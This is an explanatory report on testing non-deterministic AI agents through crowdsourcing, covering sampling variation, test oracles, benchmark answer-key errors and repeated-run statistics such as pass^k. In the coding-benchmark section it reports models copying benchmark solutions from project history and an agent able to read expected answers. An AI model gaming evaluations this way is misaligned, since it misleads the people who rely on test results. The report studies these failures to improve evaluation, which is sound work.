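# Can crowdsourced software testing evaluate non-deterministic autonomous agents?

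## What crowdtesting is and which of its assumptions agents break

In crowdsourced testing, or crowdtesting, a company gives its product to many outside people, who use it on their own devices and report what goes wrong. A platform usually recruits and pays them. The method is common for mobile apps because no in-house team owns every phone or speaks every language that customers do. Companies now also want to test AI agents, in which a language model works toward a goal by choosing its own steps and calling tools such as a database search or a payment system. Crowdtesting was developed for software that usually handles the same request the same way, but an agent may handle a request correctly one day and wrongly the next, even if its code hasn't changed.

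### How a crowdtest runs

*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual process. A manager prepares a task, consisting of the software and a list of what to test, and posts it on a platform. Workers pick the tasks that interest them, try the software and submit reports. The manager then decides whether each report contains a valid bug and whether another worker has already reported it. Workers usually receive equal pay per report, so Wang and colleagues measure cost by counting reports.

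Their data cover 218 tasks that one of China's largest platforms completed between May and July 2017. The average task drew 213 reports and yielded 26 distinct bugs. Depending on the task, workers took from 3 to 149 hours to find 90% of the bugs that were eventually found. New bugs arrived quickly at first, then more slowly, and often stopped appearing while reports kept coming. Managers can use that plateau, or a statistical estimate of the bugs still undiscovered, to decide when to stop.

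On Baidu's platform, a report consists of the input, the worker's steps, a description of the result and a screenshot. The platform received more than 1,000 reports a day, according to *Cutting Away the Confusion From Crowdtesting* (2018), and on average 82% of them duplicated another report. Reading 500 reports took a tester nearly a full working day. Duplicates have some value, because a failure is more credible when a second person hits it on a different phone. The steps are the most important part of a report, because the manager follows them to reproduce the failure. Vague steps make this difficult, according to *More than a Judge* (2026), which compares good and bad reports.

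### Oracles, regression tests and flaky tests

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a result is correct: a rule, a reference answer, a model or a person. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use the example of a function that tells whether a year is a leap year. The oracle is the calendar rule that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so the function should return false for 1900. Most programs have no rule that covers every input. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe this difficulty, usually called the test oracle problem, and point out that without an automated oracle a human has to judge the result. Crowdtesting provides many people to do this.

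A regression test checks whether a change has made something worse. If a programmer rewrites the leap-year function to make it faster, the regression test feeds it 1900 again and checks that it still returns false. The earlier version serves as the oracle, on the principle that a change should preserve what the previous version did. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) call this the Regression Oracle in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*. Nobody has to write down the correct answers, but the test also preserves old mistakes.

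A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of the software. Suppose a test places an order in a web shop and immediately looks for the confirmation. If the confirmation appears a second later, the test fails even though the shop works. Similar waiting errors accounted for 18 of the 53 flaky tests in *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025), more than any other cause. Flaky tests are a small minority in ordinary software. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) cites a survey of 22,352 Python projects that found 7,571 flaky tests among 876,186, or under 1%.

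### An agent that issues refunds

The running example is an imaginary online shop with a customer-service agent. The agent can look up an order, issue a refund or pass the conversation to an employee. Before launch, the shop writes 50 scenarios, each with a starting state, a request and a pass criterion. In one, a customer requests a refund for shoes that arrived 40 days ago, but the shop accepts returns for only 30 days. The agent passes if it issues no refund and gives the customer the correct reason. One attempt at a scenario is a run, and the full record of a run (model output, tool calls and tool results) is its trajectory.

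Such an agent has four main parts. The model produces text. The instructions contain the refund policy and the tone the shop wants. The tools act on the order database and the payment system. The scaffold is the code that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) breaks this loop into steps. The scaffold assembles a context from the conversation, the policy and any earlier tool results, and the model writes an output. The scaffold reads that output as an action, such as a database lookup. The tool returns a result, the scaffold adds it to the context, and the loop starts again.

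### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a score z for every token it knows. The scores become probabilities through the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is a setting called temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal work this out for a support agent with four possible next moves: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. With these made-up numbers, one customer in fifty would get a flat denial in reply to the same message that usually leads to a lookup. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of lookups to 87%. At temperature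 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, and the random draw disappears.

The output can still change. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, the order can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one ranks first. In a test described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers sent a Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens,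 after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the type and number of chips also affect the output, even when everything else is kept the same.

Engineers can remove this numerical variation by using routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers this way, but in its own benchmark the routines slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a worse case, in which a single request for deterministic output cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why deterministic operation remains largely confined to debugging and verification. Newer work, such as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), extends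 identical results to different types of chip. The shop could therefore run a deterministic copy of its agent for testing, if it controls the servers. That would make a particular conversation repeatable, but it would not make the agent consistent, because the next customer will word the complaint differently and may set off a different trajectory.

Tools add variation that no model setting can remove. A parcel that was in transit in the morning has arrived by the afternoon, or the payment system times out. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a random seed (the number that makes a sequence of random draws repeatable) cannot stop a database row from changing. The agent also changes its surroundings. If it issues a refund in one run, the next run starts with the refund already on the account, unless somebody resets the database. The provider may also replace the model with a newer version.

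Users are another source of variation. One tester gives the order number at once, while another has to be asked for it and argues about the policy. Even a tester who tries to repeat a conversation word for word will have to improvise as soon as the agent's replies differ. Any small difference can grow, because each step becomes part of the context for the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that repeated runs of coding agents often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies, even at temperature 0.

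### Four assumptions under strain

Crowdtesting assumes that somebody else can reproduce a reported failure. Suppose a tester reports that the agent refunded the 40-day-old shoes, but when the manager types the same messages, the agent refuses. The usual rule would make the report invalid, even though the agent did issue the refund. If the agent makes this mistake in one run out of ten, a manager who tries three times will miss it 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, add that a developer may be unable to tell a genuine defect from a chance result of sampling or a condition in the environment. A complete trajectory helps a lot, since it proves that the failure happened and sometimes allows a replay. An outside tester normally sees only the chat window, so the shop has to record the trajectory.

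The tester also needs to know the right result. With an ordinary app this is often easy, because a crash or a frozen screen is wrong under any specification. An agent can fail without any such sign. For example, it may announce a forbidden refund in a fluent and friendly message. Huo and colleagues describe correctness for agents as often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that several different responses to one request can be equally acceptable. For a late return, the agent might explain the policy and stop, or explain it and offer to fetch an employee. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in defending a verdict. A tester can point to a clause in the shop's written policy if they have it, but otherwise has only a personal sense of good service. Of the four assumptions, agents change this one least in kind, since Barr and colleagues described the difficulty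 of knowing the right result, called the oracle problem, long before agents were on the market.

Crowdtesting also assumes that one run is enough to settle a test. Ziftci and Cavalcanti, both at Google, describe a key assumption about regression tests, which is that they either always pass or always fail when nothing has been modified. Listfield (2017) explains in *Where do our flaky tests come from?* that this is useful because a failure on code that used to pass probably means something is newly wrong. Suppose the refund agent handles each of the 50 scenarios correctly in 90% of runs, independently of one another, and the shop runs all 50 on Monday and again on Tuesday without changing anything. On average, 4.5 scenarios will pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday (50 × 0.9 × 0.1), and a manager who reads the results in the ordinary way will look for four or five regressions that do not exist.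 The Regression Oracle has the same problem, because the previous version had no single behaviour to preserve, only a success rate in each scenario, and a single run provides very little information about that rate.

Finally, crowdtesting assumes that the set of bugs stays fixed during testing. The flat end of the curve that Wang and colleagues observed is reassuring only if the software does not change. With an app, the manager can simply distribute one build and leave it alone for a week. With an agent, the shop may edit the instructions after the first bad reports, or the model's provider may change the model without consulting the shop, and either change can remove some failures and introduce others. Freezing the instructions and using a fixed model version, where the provider offers one, prevents much of this. A harder problem is that even an unchanged agent's failures do not form a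 neat list. A refund error that occurs once in a thousand conversations, and only when the customer mentions a lawyer, may never appear in a crowdtest of 213 reports, so a flat curve means only that the testers have run out of common failures.

### What crowdtesting firms offer for agents

Crowdtesting firms already sell tests of agents. On its product page *Agentic AI Testing*, Applause offers to check whether an agent behaves safely, keeps to its role, completes its task, bases its answers on real sources, avoids needless steps and works with other agents. In an October 2025 blog post, *6 Crucial Testing Considerations for Agentic AI*, Applause recommends crowdtesting for a shorter list that leaves out efficiency and work with other agents. Some of the methods in the post, such as having a language model grade the output against a rubric, don't need a crowd. Its competitor Testlio says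 it coordinates testers across more than 150 countries and 600,000 devices. Testlio launched an AI product in October 2026, which Sugue (2026) describes in *Testlio launches AI copilot for software testing teams* as a tool for planning and managing crowdtests, with no mention of testing agents. These are all the firms' own accounts of what they sell. Applause says unpredictable behaviour is one reason agents are hard to test, but it doesn't state in either text how many runs each scenario gets or what share of known failures its testers find.

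## Deciding what counts as a pass

Before the shop can measure how often its refund agent fails, somebody has to define failure. Barr and colleagues compare real test oracles with an imaginary one that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct work, and complete if it accepts all correct work. In general no oracle can be both, so whoever writes one has to decide whether it is worse to accept bad work or to reject good work.

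Some oracles need a formal specification, but the shop has only a refund policy in ordinary English, which no program can execute directly. Its agent rarely crashes, so checking for crashes would catch few failures, and no employee has time to read thousands of trajectories.

Completeness is especially hard to achieve when testing an agent because many different trajectories can be correct. τ-bench, a widely used benchmark from the company Sierra, has an agent handle requests from a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a τ-bench airline task in which the agent has to change a flight, change the passenger and add bags. The answer key listed one order for these steps, although the airline's policy allowed three. In another task, the key required a booking with no checked bags, although one with three free bags would have been just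 as good.

The shop can choose among four kinds of check. As an example, suppose a customer wants a refund for shoes that cost $80 and arrived 12 days ago, within the 30-day limit. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before changing anything on an account, and to return the price paid to the original card.

### Checking the final state

The simplest check is to ignore the conversation and look at the database afterwards. It should contain one new refund of $80 for this order, to the original card. This catches an agent that announces a refund without issuing one, refunds the wrong amount or pays twice. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the March 2026 version of the benchmark, scores its banking tasks this way. An agent succeeds if it makes the correct updates to the database, however well or badly it handles the conversation.

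Suppose the agent issues the refund to anyone who enters the order number, without confirming who they are. The database is still correct, so the run passes. A state check also misses false statements in the agent's reply, such as a promise that the money will arrive tomorrow.

When the right outcome is no change, a database check can also pass an agent that does nothing. In the earlier scenario with the 40-day-old shoes, the agent should refuse, so an agent that never acts leaves the database in the correct state. ddkang reports in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of τ-bench tasks. *Veritas*, a 2026 paper on building checkers for agents, found the same weakness in 24 airline tasks in the successor τ²-bench, where the reference solution changes nothing in the database and the checker cannot tell a correct run from inaction. The shop can reduce the problem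 by pairing its scenarios. If it adds a matching scenario in which the shoes arrived 12 days ago, an agent that does nothing will fail one of the two.

The shop also has to choose how much of the database to compare. A check that covers only the refund will miss an agent that also changes the customer's address. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 tasks designed to reveal such side effects. In one, a user asks the agent to forward an email from Alice, but two of her messages have the same subject, and forwarding either without asking counts as an unauthorized action. But comparing everything will fail good runs over trivial differences. The shop could list the fields that a refund may change, ignore timestamps and log entries, and treat any other change as a failure.

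### Rules for the steps along the way

A trajectory rule would catch the refund to a stranger. For example, the shop could require that a customer pass an identity check before the agent issues them a refund. A short program can scan the tool calls for refunds that break the rule. Other useful rules might forbid refunding more than the price paid or viewing another customer's account.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied four such rules to agents on τ-bench's airline tasks. The agents had to verify identity, charge and refund the correct amounts, make no unauthorized changes and resist attempts to get around the policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation for every model. Rabanser and colleagues used an LLM judge to look for violations in the full trajectories, and acknowledge that the judge may be unreliable. Code could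 check some of these rules without that risk, including whether the agent verified identity before issuing a refund.

Rules are most useful for actions that change something. Cuadron and colleagues compared trajectories with reference solutions and counted how many more or fewer tool calls of each type the agent made. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing call that changed data reduced the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing call that only read data reduced them by 19%. Part of this gap comes from how τ-bench scores runs, because it compares the final database with the expected one and an extra change will usually make them differ. Calls that change data made up only 14–18% of all steps, so the shop can check them strictly and still let the agent look things up in any order.

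If the rules are too detailed, the agent fails for taking a different but valid route. A July 2026 guide from the software company Red Hat suggests listing the tools that each request should trigger and comparing the list with the tools the agent called. A greeting, for instance, should trigger none. The comparison ignores order, which leaves the agent some freedom. For refunds, though, it would be too loose on its own, because an agent that pays before checking identity calls the same two tools as one that checks first. A rule such as "identity before refund" also has a gap, because an agent that checks identity and then stops doesn't break it, so the shop needs the state check to detect the missing refund.

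### Comparing related requests

A metamorphic relation describes how the results of two related tests should compare, without giving the correct result of either. For instance, adding a maximum price to a product search should never produce more results. Barr and colleagues call this a partial oracle because it can expose some errors but cannot show that a result is right.

The basic relation for the refund agent is that rewording a request about the same order should not change the refund. The shop can write other relations by changing the facts. If the shoes had cost $90, the refund should be $10 higher. If they had arrived 40 days ago, the agent should refuse the refund. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather, should not change the result.

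Such relations suit crowdtesting because testers do not need to know the policy. The shop could give 20 testers identical copies of the order and ask each to request a refund in their own words. If 17 receive $80 and three receive $74, the shop has found a problem without looking up the correct amount.

Rabanser and colleagues ran a related test with a language model in place of the crowd. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and divided the success rate on the paraphrases by the success rate on the original wording. Most models performed well despite simulated tool failures, but their sensitivity to rewording varied substantially. They still used the benchmark's answer key to judge each run, whereas a pure metamorphic test would only have compared the outcomes with one another.

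A metamorphic relation cannot catch a consistent mistake. If the agent never checks identity, it treats all 20 testers alike and passes. Two runs can also end differently by chance, even if the customer types the same words, so the shop has to compare success rates over many runs before it concludes that the wording caused the difference.

### LLM judges with a written rubric

Some requirements are hard to express in code, such as explaining a refusal correctly, avoiding promises the shop cannot keep and staying polite to a rude customer. An LLM judge can read the trajectory and grade it against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A judge that sees only the chat may pass an agent that announces a refund but never issues it, and may be unable to tell whether the agent ran the identity check.

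The wording of the rubric matters too. "Handled the request well" leaves the judge to invent a standard, while "told the customer the amount and that the money takes up to five days" describes something it can find in the text. Gupta and Chandwani (2026), in *LH-Bench*, tested the effect of better rubrics on 92 runs in which agents turned graphic designs into working web pages. Three language models graded the runs. With rubrics that a language model had written, the average agreement between pairs of judges was κ = 0.46. With rubrics that experienced engineers had written around events visible in the transcript, it rose to 0.60. The statistic κ corrects for agreement by luck:

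κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. These figures show that clearer rubrics made the judges more consistent with one another. They do not show that the judges were right, because three models can share the same blind spot.

The table below applies the four checks to the $80 refund. It assumes the agent repeats the behaviour in the left column whenever a customer rewords the request, unless the row describes a change.

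| What the agent does | Final state | Identity rule | Reworded request | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks identity, refunds $80, explains correctly | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Refunds $80 without checking identity | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fails it only if the judge sees the tool calls |
| Checks identity and announces a refund, but issues none | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fails it only if the judge sees the tool calls |
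| Checks identity, then refunds $80 to polite customers and $95 to angry ones | Fail for angry customers | Pass | Fail | Depends on whether the rubric gives the amount |
| Checks identity and refunds $80, but falsely promises the money tomorrow | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fails it if the rubric covers delivery times |

No column catches all four faults, so the shop will want a combination. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sensible order in which code checks the facts first and the LLM judge then grades only what code cannot check reliably, such as the quality of an explanation. The judge cannot overturn a failed check, so an agent that writes a persuasive message still fails if the refund is missing.

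### How often automatic verdicts match experts

Vaghasiya and colleagues also measured how well existing checkers work. Three experts reviewed 496 trajectories from four tool-use benchmarks, including the tool calls and the changes they caused, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). The official verdict matched the experts' in 69% of cases on LiveMCPBench and 87% on MCP-Atlas, which both use LLM judges. It matched in 80% on BFCL and 90% on the retail part of τ²-bench, which both rely mainly on coded checks. The ranges overlap and the tasks differ, so this is not evidence that one kind of checker is generally better.

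In BFCL, some runs failed because of a punctuation mark or a data difference that had nothing to do with the task. In τ²-bench, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708. The checker searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights, and failed the run. Another customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to an employee without making either return. That run passed because the database had not changed and the criteria did not explicitly require a return. LiveMCPBench's scoring program normally uses a language model to write new criteria each time it grades a task, so the same behaviour can be held to a stricter standard on one day than on another.

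Checking with code first and then with an LLM judge did better. On 70 tasks with six models, the combined verdict matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases, or 95.5%. That rate is a little less impressive than it looks, because the experts passed 365 of the runs and a checker that passed everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time. The published counts give a chance-corrected agreement (κ) of about 0.83, which is still high. All 19 disagreements were runs that the experts passed and the combined method failed, so it passed none of the 55 runs that the experts failed. However, 348 runs satisfied the coded checks and the final verdict passed 346 of them, so the judge can have changed very few results. The experiment is good evidence for well-designed state checks but provides little evidence about the reliability of LLM judges. Vaghasiya and colleagues also designed the tasks themselves,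 and agreement might be lower on tasks from elsewhere.

Expert review is slow, which limits how often such a comparison can be made. The review took 89 hours, or 10.8 minutes per trajectory. At that rate, reviewing one run of each of the shop's 50 scenarios would take nine hours. A more realistic plan is to have experts review a sample, including some runs that passed, and to correct the automatic checks wherever the verdicts differ.

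### Errors in τ-bench

An answer key can be wrong even if the code that applies it works perfectly. Cuadron and colleagues, at Amazon, read all the airline and retail tasks in the original τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues report that this audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, and they used only the other 26 for their main results. Cuadron and colleagues also judged that 31 of the airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and the benchmark accepts only one.

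They then corrected the answers, clarified the instructions and retested three models. Each score is the average of three runs of the airline tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. Some of the improvement may have come from the clearer instructions, which made the tasks easier as well as fairer. Either way, a company that used the original scores to choose among the three models would have picked the wrong one.

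More runs cannot repair this kind of error. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in a share p of its runs, and the checker wrongly fails a share a of the good runs and wrongly passes a share b of the bad ones. The measured success rate is then

m = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

With a = 10% and b = 30%, an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time scores 84%, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 78%. The real difference of ten points shrinks to six, and more runs would not correct this. The calculation assumes that the checker errs at the same rates with both agents, but in the τ-bench audit the corrections added 34 points to GPT-5's score and only 9 to Qwen's.

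Errors in the answer key also distort other measurements. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were and compared the replies with the results. Most agents looked better calibrated on the 26 clean tasks than on the full set. An agent that solves a task and is confident that it did will appear overconfident if the key marks its answer wrong.

Sometimes either the answer key or the policy could be at fault. The airline's policy allows the agent to compensate a customer for a delay "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the reservation. Cuadron and colleagues read this to mean that a customer who keeps the reservation gets nothing, and they corrected an answer that awarded $150. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, considers both this strict reading and a more generous one defensible. In two τ²-bench tasks where the key followed the generous reading,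 three models succeeded in only one of 24 runs, because the agents usually followed the strict one. Cao found seven airline tasks in which the policy's wording allowed more than one reasonable action. GPT-5 succeeded in 32% of its runs on those tasks and 65% on the others.

τ³-bench, which adopted many corrections from outside audits, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven on Cao's list. But Cao points out that the changes to those seven affected the users' instructions or the expected answers and left the policy itself alone. Two tasks that turn on the same unclear clause now have opposite correct answers. In one the agent should upgrade a ticket in order to make it changeable, and in the other it should refuse to.

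The shop can avoid some of this by examining its policy before writing any answers. Cao's audit checks whether a clause covers the situation, deals with borderline cases, fits with the other clauses and depends on anything unstated. "Returns within 30 days" fails because it does not specify whether the period starts with the order or the delivery. Outside testers could help find such clauses. If ten of them split six to four over the same case, the shop should rewrite the clause before testing the agent. The shop can also build limits into the tools. Cao found two unclear clauses in the retail policy as well, but neither affected any of the 114 retail tasks. Cao suggests this is because the tools blocked the disputed actions, but treats the explanation as a hypothesis because there were only two sets of tasks to compare.

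### Errors in coding benchmarks

A program either passes its tests or fails them, so coding may seem easier to grade. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a problem description and has to change the code, and hidden tests from the original project check whether the change works. Three engineers reviewed each task before OpenAI published the collection in 2024.

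OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task's tests rejected valid solutions that lacked a function named get_annotation, a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. However, about 82 of the audited tasks were flawed, which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

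The tests also accept bad work. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for strengthening them that adds tests for code the existing ones never reach, then generates plausible but wrong solutions and writes tests that reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had previously passed, or about 20%. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) notes that all 30 of the leading entries changed rank. But before the main experiment, the researchers had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the reference solution. Making tests stricter can easily cause them to reject good work too.

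OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Reviewers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. They disagreed most about tests that are too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent-assisted reviewers in 4.1%. By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the benchmark, which must include some broken tasks if only about 70% are sound.

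An agent can also pass without doing the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied SWE-Bench Pro solutions from the project's change history, and that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark from its coding index for this reason. A model may also remember the answer. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not clearly request, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. The refund agent could look up the answer if its tools can open the table where the shop stores the expected refunds. The shop should keep that table where the agent cannot open it and inspect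 a few successful trajectories for shortcuts.

Several benchmarks now receive regular repairs. In May 2026, 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line work, were fixed, and one leading agent's score rose by 12.1%. Language models do part of this auditing. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes how GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched τ-bench trajectories for answers that conflicted with the policy or the database, and had to cite evidence from the transcript for each label. Such audits also need checking. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* cites a comparison with defects that benchmark maintainers had acknowledged. The comparison found that detection rates could be overstated by up to 54 percentage points if a defect counted as detected whenever the auditor flagged the task, whether or not the auditor had named the right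 defect.

### What developers of agents check

Most tests that developers write for agents avoid these difficulties by checking the parts that behave predictably. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests in 439 applications and 39 frameworks for building agents. More than 70% of the testing effort went into predictable parts, such as tools and the code that coordinates them, and less than 5% went into the part where the model decides what to do. Prompts, the instructions to the model, appeared in about 1% of the tests.

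Developers mostly adapted familiar techniques. One is membership testing, which accepts an output if it contains an expected item. This tolerates variation in wording but can be far too lenient. A test for the word "refund" would accept both "I have issued your refund" and "I cannot issue a refund". Another technique is negative testing, which checks that the program responds properly to bad input. Only about 1% of the tests used methods made for unpredictable output, such as DeepEval, a software library for grading what language models write.

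Hasan and colleagues call this approach rational but incomplete. It makes sense to test the refund tool thoroughly, because an error there would affect every conversation and an ordinary test can find it. But such tests often replace the model with prepared answers, so they cannot show whether the real agent would call the tool for the wrong customer. The study covers unit tests in open-source projects, and companies may evaluate their agents elsewhere. If the shop's own test suite is similar, the shop will have to write new pass criteria for the agent's decisions. It will also have to give the crowdtesting firm a way to check them against the database and the tool calls, which testers cannot see from the chat window.

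## Choosing how many times to run each test

Once a program can check whether a run passed, the shop can repeat each scenario as often as its budget allows. A dozen repeats may be enough to show that one version of the agent is clearly better than another, but ruling out a rare but expensive mistake can take hundreds.

### Calculating success rates from repeated runs

Pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, credit pass@k to research on code generation and pass^k to the original τ-bench paper. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a scenario, the estimates are

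pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and equals 0 if b is larger than a. The formulas consider every possible group of k runs and give the share of groups with at least one success, or with nothing but successes. They work only if n is at least as large as k.

Suppose the refund agent passes a scenario in 8 of 10 runs, so its pass@1 is 0.8. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs. Only two runs failed, so every group of five contains a success and pass@5 is 1. Fifty-six of the groups contain no failures, so pass^5 is 56/252, or about 0.22.

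Milletarì and Kundu show that raising the observed success rate to the fifth power, which here gives 0.8^5 = 0.33, overestimates pass^5 on average. The 0.8 is only an estimate from ten runs, and an estimate that is too high raises the fifth power more than an equally low one reduces it. For an agent with a true success rate of 80%, the average result after ten runs is 0.41 with this shortcut and the correct 0.33 with the formula above. The formula's estimate for any one scenario is still rough. Seven successes would have given a pass^5 of 0.08, and nine would have given 0.50. The shop should calculate pass^5 for each scenario and then average over all 50.

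The estimates also assume that the runs do not affect one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds when earlier runs leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. The shop therefore has to reset the customer's account before every run.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose there are two versions of the refund agent. Agent A passes each of the 50 scenarios 80% of the time, while Agent B always passes 40 of them and always fails the other ten.

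| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

If the shop runs each scenario once, both agents will pass about 40, and the shop can't tell them apart. But they need different remedies. Agent A may fail any customer, while Agent B fails the same ten scenarios every time, so the shop can fix those failures or send such requests to an employee.

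A high pass@5 is useful when somebody can check the results and keep a good one. A programmer can ask a coding agent for five attempts and use whichever passes the tests. The shop cannot do this with refunds, because the money has left its account by the time anyone notices that the first attempt was wrong. Pass^k is therefore more relevant for the shop.

Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on τ-bench's retail tasks and had a pass^8 of 25%. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would be only 2%. The agent must have handled some tasks very reliably and others poorly.

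Newer models show the same pattern. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four models 50 banking tasks and ran each task eight times per model. Half the tasks involved a conversation with a simulated bank employee who could approve payments or change the instructions. The results on those 25 tasks were as follows.

| Model | Success in a single run | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times |
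|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 18 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 14 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 19 | 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 22 | 0 |

Grok passed almost every task at least once but no task every time. Sol failed 11 tasks in all eight runs but was the most consistent on the rest. With only 25 tasks, the differences in single-run success were too small to show which model was best.

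A single run can miss a serious fault. In one of the other 25 tasks, which involved no further conversation, the agents had to credit a customer for returned goods. All four models charged the customer twice for the same processing fees in most of their runs, and the most common version of the mistake cost the customer $344.20. Opus earned full marks in two of its eight runs, so a bank that tested Opus on the task only once would have had about a one-in-four chance of seeing nothing wrong.

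*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 13 models three times on each of 97 tasks based on industrial quality projects, in which an agent must stop or change course if a check fails. Each model solved between 23% and 37% of the tasks at least once (pass@3), and between 10% and 29% all three times (pass^3). Of the 31 tasks where the agent should have stopped, GPT-6-astra solved ten all three times and never solved the other 21, much like Agent B. Kimi-k3 solved 11 of the 31 at least once, but only three every time.

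A stronger model may improve mainly by becoming more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares two models, Luna and Sol, in agents that search for the root cause of a problem. With Luna, the weaker model, the agents solved 32–36% of the cases in some but not all of three attempts. With Sol, this figure fell to 7–8%, while the share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2–7 points. Luna's inconsistency also affected its overall score, which was 62%, 69% and 76% in three identical passes in the coding agent Codex.

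### How much benchmark scores vary

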